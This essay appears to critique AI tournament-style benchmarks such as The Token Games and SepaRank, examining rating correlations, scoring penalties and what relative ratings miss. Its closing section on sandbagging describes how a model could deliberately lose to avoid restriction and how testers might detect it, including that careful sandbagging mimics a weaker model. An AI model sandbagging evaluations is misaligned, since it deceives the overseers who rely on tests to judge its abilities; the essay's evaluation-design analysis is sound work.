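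The Token Games includes more models and has firmer results. Henniger and Poesia tested 15 correlations, some of which could look significant by luck, and report that all 15 survive a Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of getting a correlation that strong by chance) by the number of tests. But their appendix gives corrected values of 0.098 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.057 for SWE-Bench Pro, both above the 0.05 limit. All 15 survive a less strict correction.

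### Wide pools and near-equals

The ranking of a pool that runs from very weak to very strong models will correlate with almost any test. Critique-resilient benchmarking, in which rival models look for errors in each other's answers, ranked eight models that fall into three groups: four recent models close together at the top, three older or smaller ones next, and GPT-3.5 last.

The correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 that Marro and colleagues report are little evidence that the method can put the top four models in the right order. If a mathematics competition produced the same three groups (the top four, the next three and GPT-3.5) but an unrelated order within each, the average correlation would still be 0.83. This is the variance of the ranks when each is replaced by its group's average (2.5, 6 or 8), which is 4.375, divided by the variance of the ranks from 1 to 8, which is 5.25.

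SepaRank, the game in which setters try to divide the solvers' opinions, also had a wide pool, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. Han and colleagues compared its scores with 13 benchmarks and found correlations from 0.61 to 0.95. The correlation with GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that no longer separates the leading models, was 0.86. They also extracted a single common factor from the benchmarks, much as psychologists do to estimate general intelligence. SepaRank scores from a run with reasoning switched on correlated at 0.95 with this factor. But a strong common factor is to be expected when some models in a pool are better than others at nearly everything.

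People choosing between leading models need to know how models of similar ability rank. The table shows the five highest-rated models in The Token Games, with their benchmark scores in per cent. The last row gives rank correlations for these five models alone, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Duel rating | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI | GPQA Diamond | TextQuests | SWE-Bench Pro |
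|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 40.3 | 65.0 | 92.0 | 42.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 43.6 | 77.5 | 93.5 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1337 | 42.2 | 67.5 | 92.0 | 40.1 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1311 | 45.9 | 73.3 | 94.1 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1280 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 91.4 | 37.0 | 60.9 |
| Correlation with duel rating | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Five models are too few to show that the true correlations are low, and choosing them by duel rating lowers the measured correlations somewhat. Still, across these five models, the four benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro correlate much more strongly with each other (from 0.5 to nearly 1) than with the duel ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on three of those benchmarks and second on the other, but fourth in the duels.

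### The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Henniger and Poesia argue that duels separate the leading models better than fixed benchmarks do, but the figures support this for only some benchmarks. The top five models span 29 per cent of the full range of duel ratings, compared with 16 per cent of the range of scores on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The same five span 34 per cent of the range on ARC-AGI and 31 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly more than in duels.

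Nearly two-thirds of the spread in the leaders' duel ratings comes from GPT-5.4's 301-point lead over GPT-5.5. Henniger and Poesia note that the two models are almost indistinguishable on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on both, and it also leads on ARC-AGI and SWE-Bench Pro. The duels therefore can't simply be magnifying a small difference that the benchmarks also detect, because these benchmarks favor GPT-5.5.

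The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 comes almost entirely from setting puzzles, since both models solved nearly everything they faced. GPT-5.4 may really be better at setting them. The three solvers that tried the puzzles after the duels solved 23 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 34 per cent of GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.4 also made fewer mistakes in its own solutions.

The rules may also exaggerate the difference. Hashing appears in 48.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 as a setter halves if unsolved puzzles count as draws. GPT-5.4 also seems to have worked longer. It averaged about 22,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output per call, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-5.5, although both ran at their highest reasoning setting. Long output doesn't guarantee success, since Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 16,000 tokens and came fifteenth, but a rerun with equal limits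 would show how much of the gap remains.

GPT-5.4 probably writes harder puzzles, though the margin depends on the rules. That doesn't make it the more capable model overall, and GPT-5.5 scores higher on most of the benchmarks.

### A strong solver in fourteenth place

GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89.3 per cent of its opponents' valid puzzles, the fifth-best rate among the 18 entries, but its duel rating of 739 put it fourteenth. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 69.5 per cent yet had a rating of 1000, which implies that it should score about 82 per cent in duels against GPT-5.5 at low effort.

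The points from setting puzzles explain this. Each model sets seven per duel. GPT-5.5 at low effort got the solutions to its own puzzles wrong so often that it gave away about 4.6 points per duel, while its good puzzles earned only 0.7. Haiku gave away about 0.2 points and earned 0.1.

A model that keeps submitting wrong solutions to its own challenges could have a real weakness. The instructions warn setters twice about the penalty for a wrong solution, so the model either can't recognise its errors or doesn't check for them. Henniger and Poesia consider accurate self-assessment part of what a duel tests, and it matters to anyone who plans to use a model's work without checking it.

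On the other hand, the organisers chose the size of the penalty, and it rewards caution. A setter loses nothing when its puzzle is too easy, but loses a point when an ambitious one fails. If failed puzzles counted as draws, GPT-5.5 at low effort would do better than Haiku in both roles.

The penalty for failed puzzles seems to lower the duel rating's correlation with most of the benchmarks. The share of rounds a model wins as setter has no such penalty, since a failed puzzle counts the same as an easy one, and it correlates more strongly than the duel rating with four of the five benchmarks. With Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the correlation is 0.81 instead of 0.69. With SWE-Bench Pro, it is lower, at 0.57 instead of 0.72. GLM-5.2 reduces the duel rating's correlation with Humanity's Last Exam more than any other model does. It came fourth of 14 on that exam but twelfth in the duels,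 where it got a third of its own solutions wrong. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.78. Henniger and Poesia list a GPQA Diamond score for GPT-5.5 at low effort but none for the other four benchmarks, so those comparisons leave it out.

Marro and colleagues warn against treating a model's skill at setting challenges as a general capability, and they compare only their solver ratings with outside benchmarks. Xu and colleagues instead give setting and solving equal weight in MathDuels.

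*Environment Duels* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting three scores without combining them. Each model writes a task and a hint, and every model attempts every task both with and without the hint. Capable solvers should fail a good task without the hint but succeed with it, which helps distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. After the models revised their tasks once, the success rate without the hint fell from 84.9 to 78.5 per cent, while the improvement from the hint grew from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points.

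### What a relative rating leaves out

If every model in a pool improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change. Organisers could get an absolute measure by adding problems whose difficulty for people is known. Suppose half of all professional mathematicians can solve a problem, and a Rasch fit puts a model two logits above it. The model should then solve problems of that difficulty about 88 per cent of the time. Organisers could use this to compare the model with mathematicians, but only on similar problems, because the problems that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people.

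A risk threshold concerns what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended computer network without help. A model's rank in a tournament doesn't show whether it can do this, because perhaps every model in the pool can, or none can. An absolute score on mathematics or programming puzzles would also be indirect evidence, since an intrusion takes other skills. A tournament could still help testers set priorities. If a new model finishes far ahead of models they have already examined, they have good reason to test it for dangerous abilities soon.

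Ratings from short questions are also a weak guide to long tasks with tools. As solvers, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had success rates of 98.9 and 97.6 per cent, which are too close to show which is better at puzzles. But if a job had 50 steps and a single error ruined it, a model that got 98.9 per cent of steps right would finish 58 per cent of such jobs, while one that got 97.6 per cent right would finish 30 per cent. In practice a model can often notice and repair an error, but a solver that gives one final answer can't show that skill.

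SWE-Bench Pro is probably the closest of these benchmarks to everyday work with tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.0 per cent on it, ahead of GPT-5.4 mini with 37.9 and Grok 4.20 with 26.3, although both solved far more puzzles than Haiku in The Token Games.

### Models that hold back

A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, for example if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Suppose a model could win 90 per cent of its games against an opponent but deliberately loses a third of those it could win. Its record falls to 60 per cent, and its rating lead shrinks from 382 points to 70. The rating formula treats the lost games as ordinary defeats, so the opponent also looks stronger than it is. A model can also sandbag as a setter, just by writing easy puzzles.

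When a program checks the answers, a model can underperform on purpose but can't fake a correct solution. A high solver rating is therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than a low rating is that the model lacks it.

Gould and colleagues mention early sandbagging as a strategy that such tournaments might expose, but they didn't test for it. SKATE's format would suit a test, because a model guessing at random among the four options would miss 20 times in a row only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A model that does much worse than chance may know the right answer and be avoiding it, or it may have fallen for a misleading question, as four of SKATE's six models apparently did on one. A model would look suspicious if it fell below chance on many questions that don't mislead similar models.

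A Rasch fit can reveal careless sandbagging. A solver four logits above a set of 200 questions should miss about four of them. If it misses 40 but does well on much harder questions, something other than ability is affecting its answers. A model that sandbagged more carefully would fail only the hardest questions, and its results would look like those of a weaker model.

A model might also set hard, valid puzzles and then fail similar ones as a solver. This is weaker evidence because it can have innocent explanations. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9 per cent of its opponents' puzzles but only 82.8 per cent of its own when it saw them again without its notes. Its own puzzles were harder, and some may have depended on secrets it could no longer recover.

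Testers could change the model's reasons to hold back by presenting the same puzzles as ordinary work, with no mention of a contest, and see whether the success rate rises. This test would fail if the model recognised the puzzles and still held back. If testers can train the model, they could also give it a few correct solutions to learn from. A large improvement after so little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.
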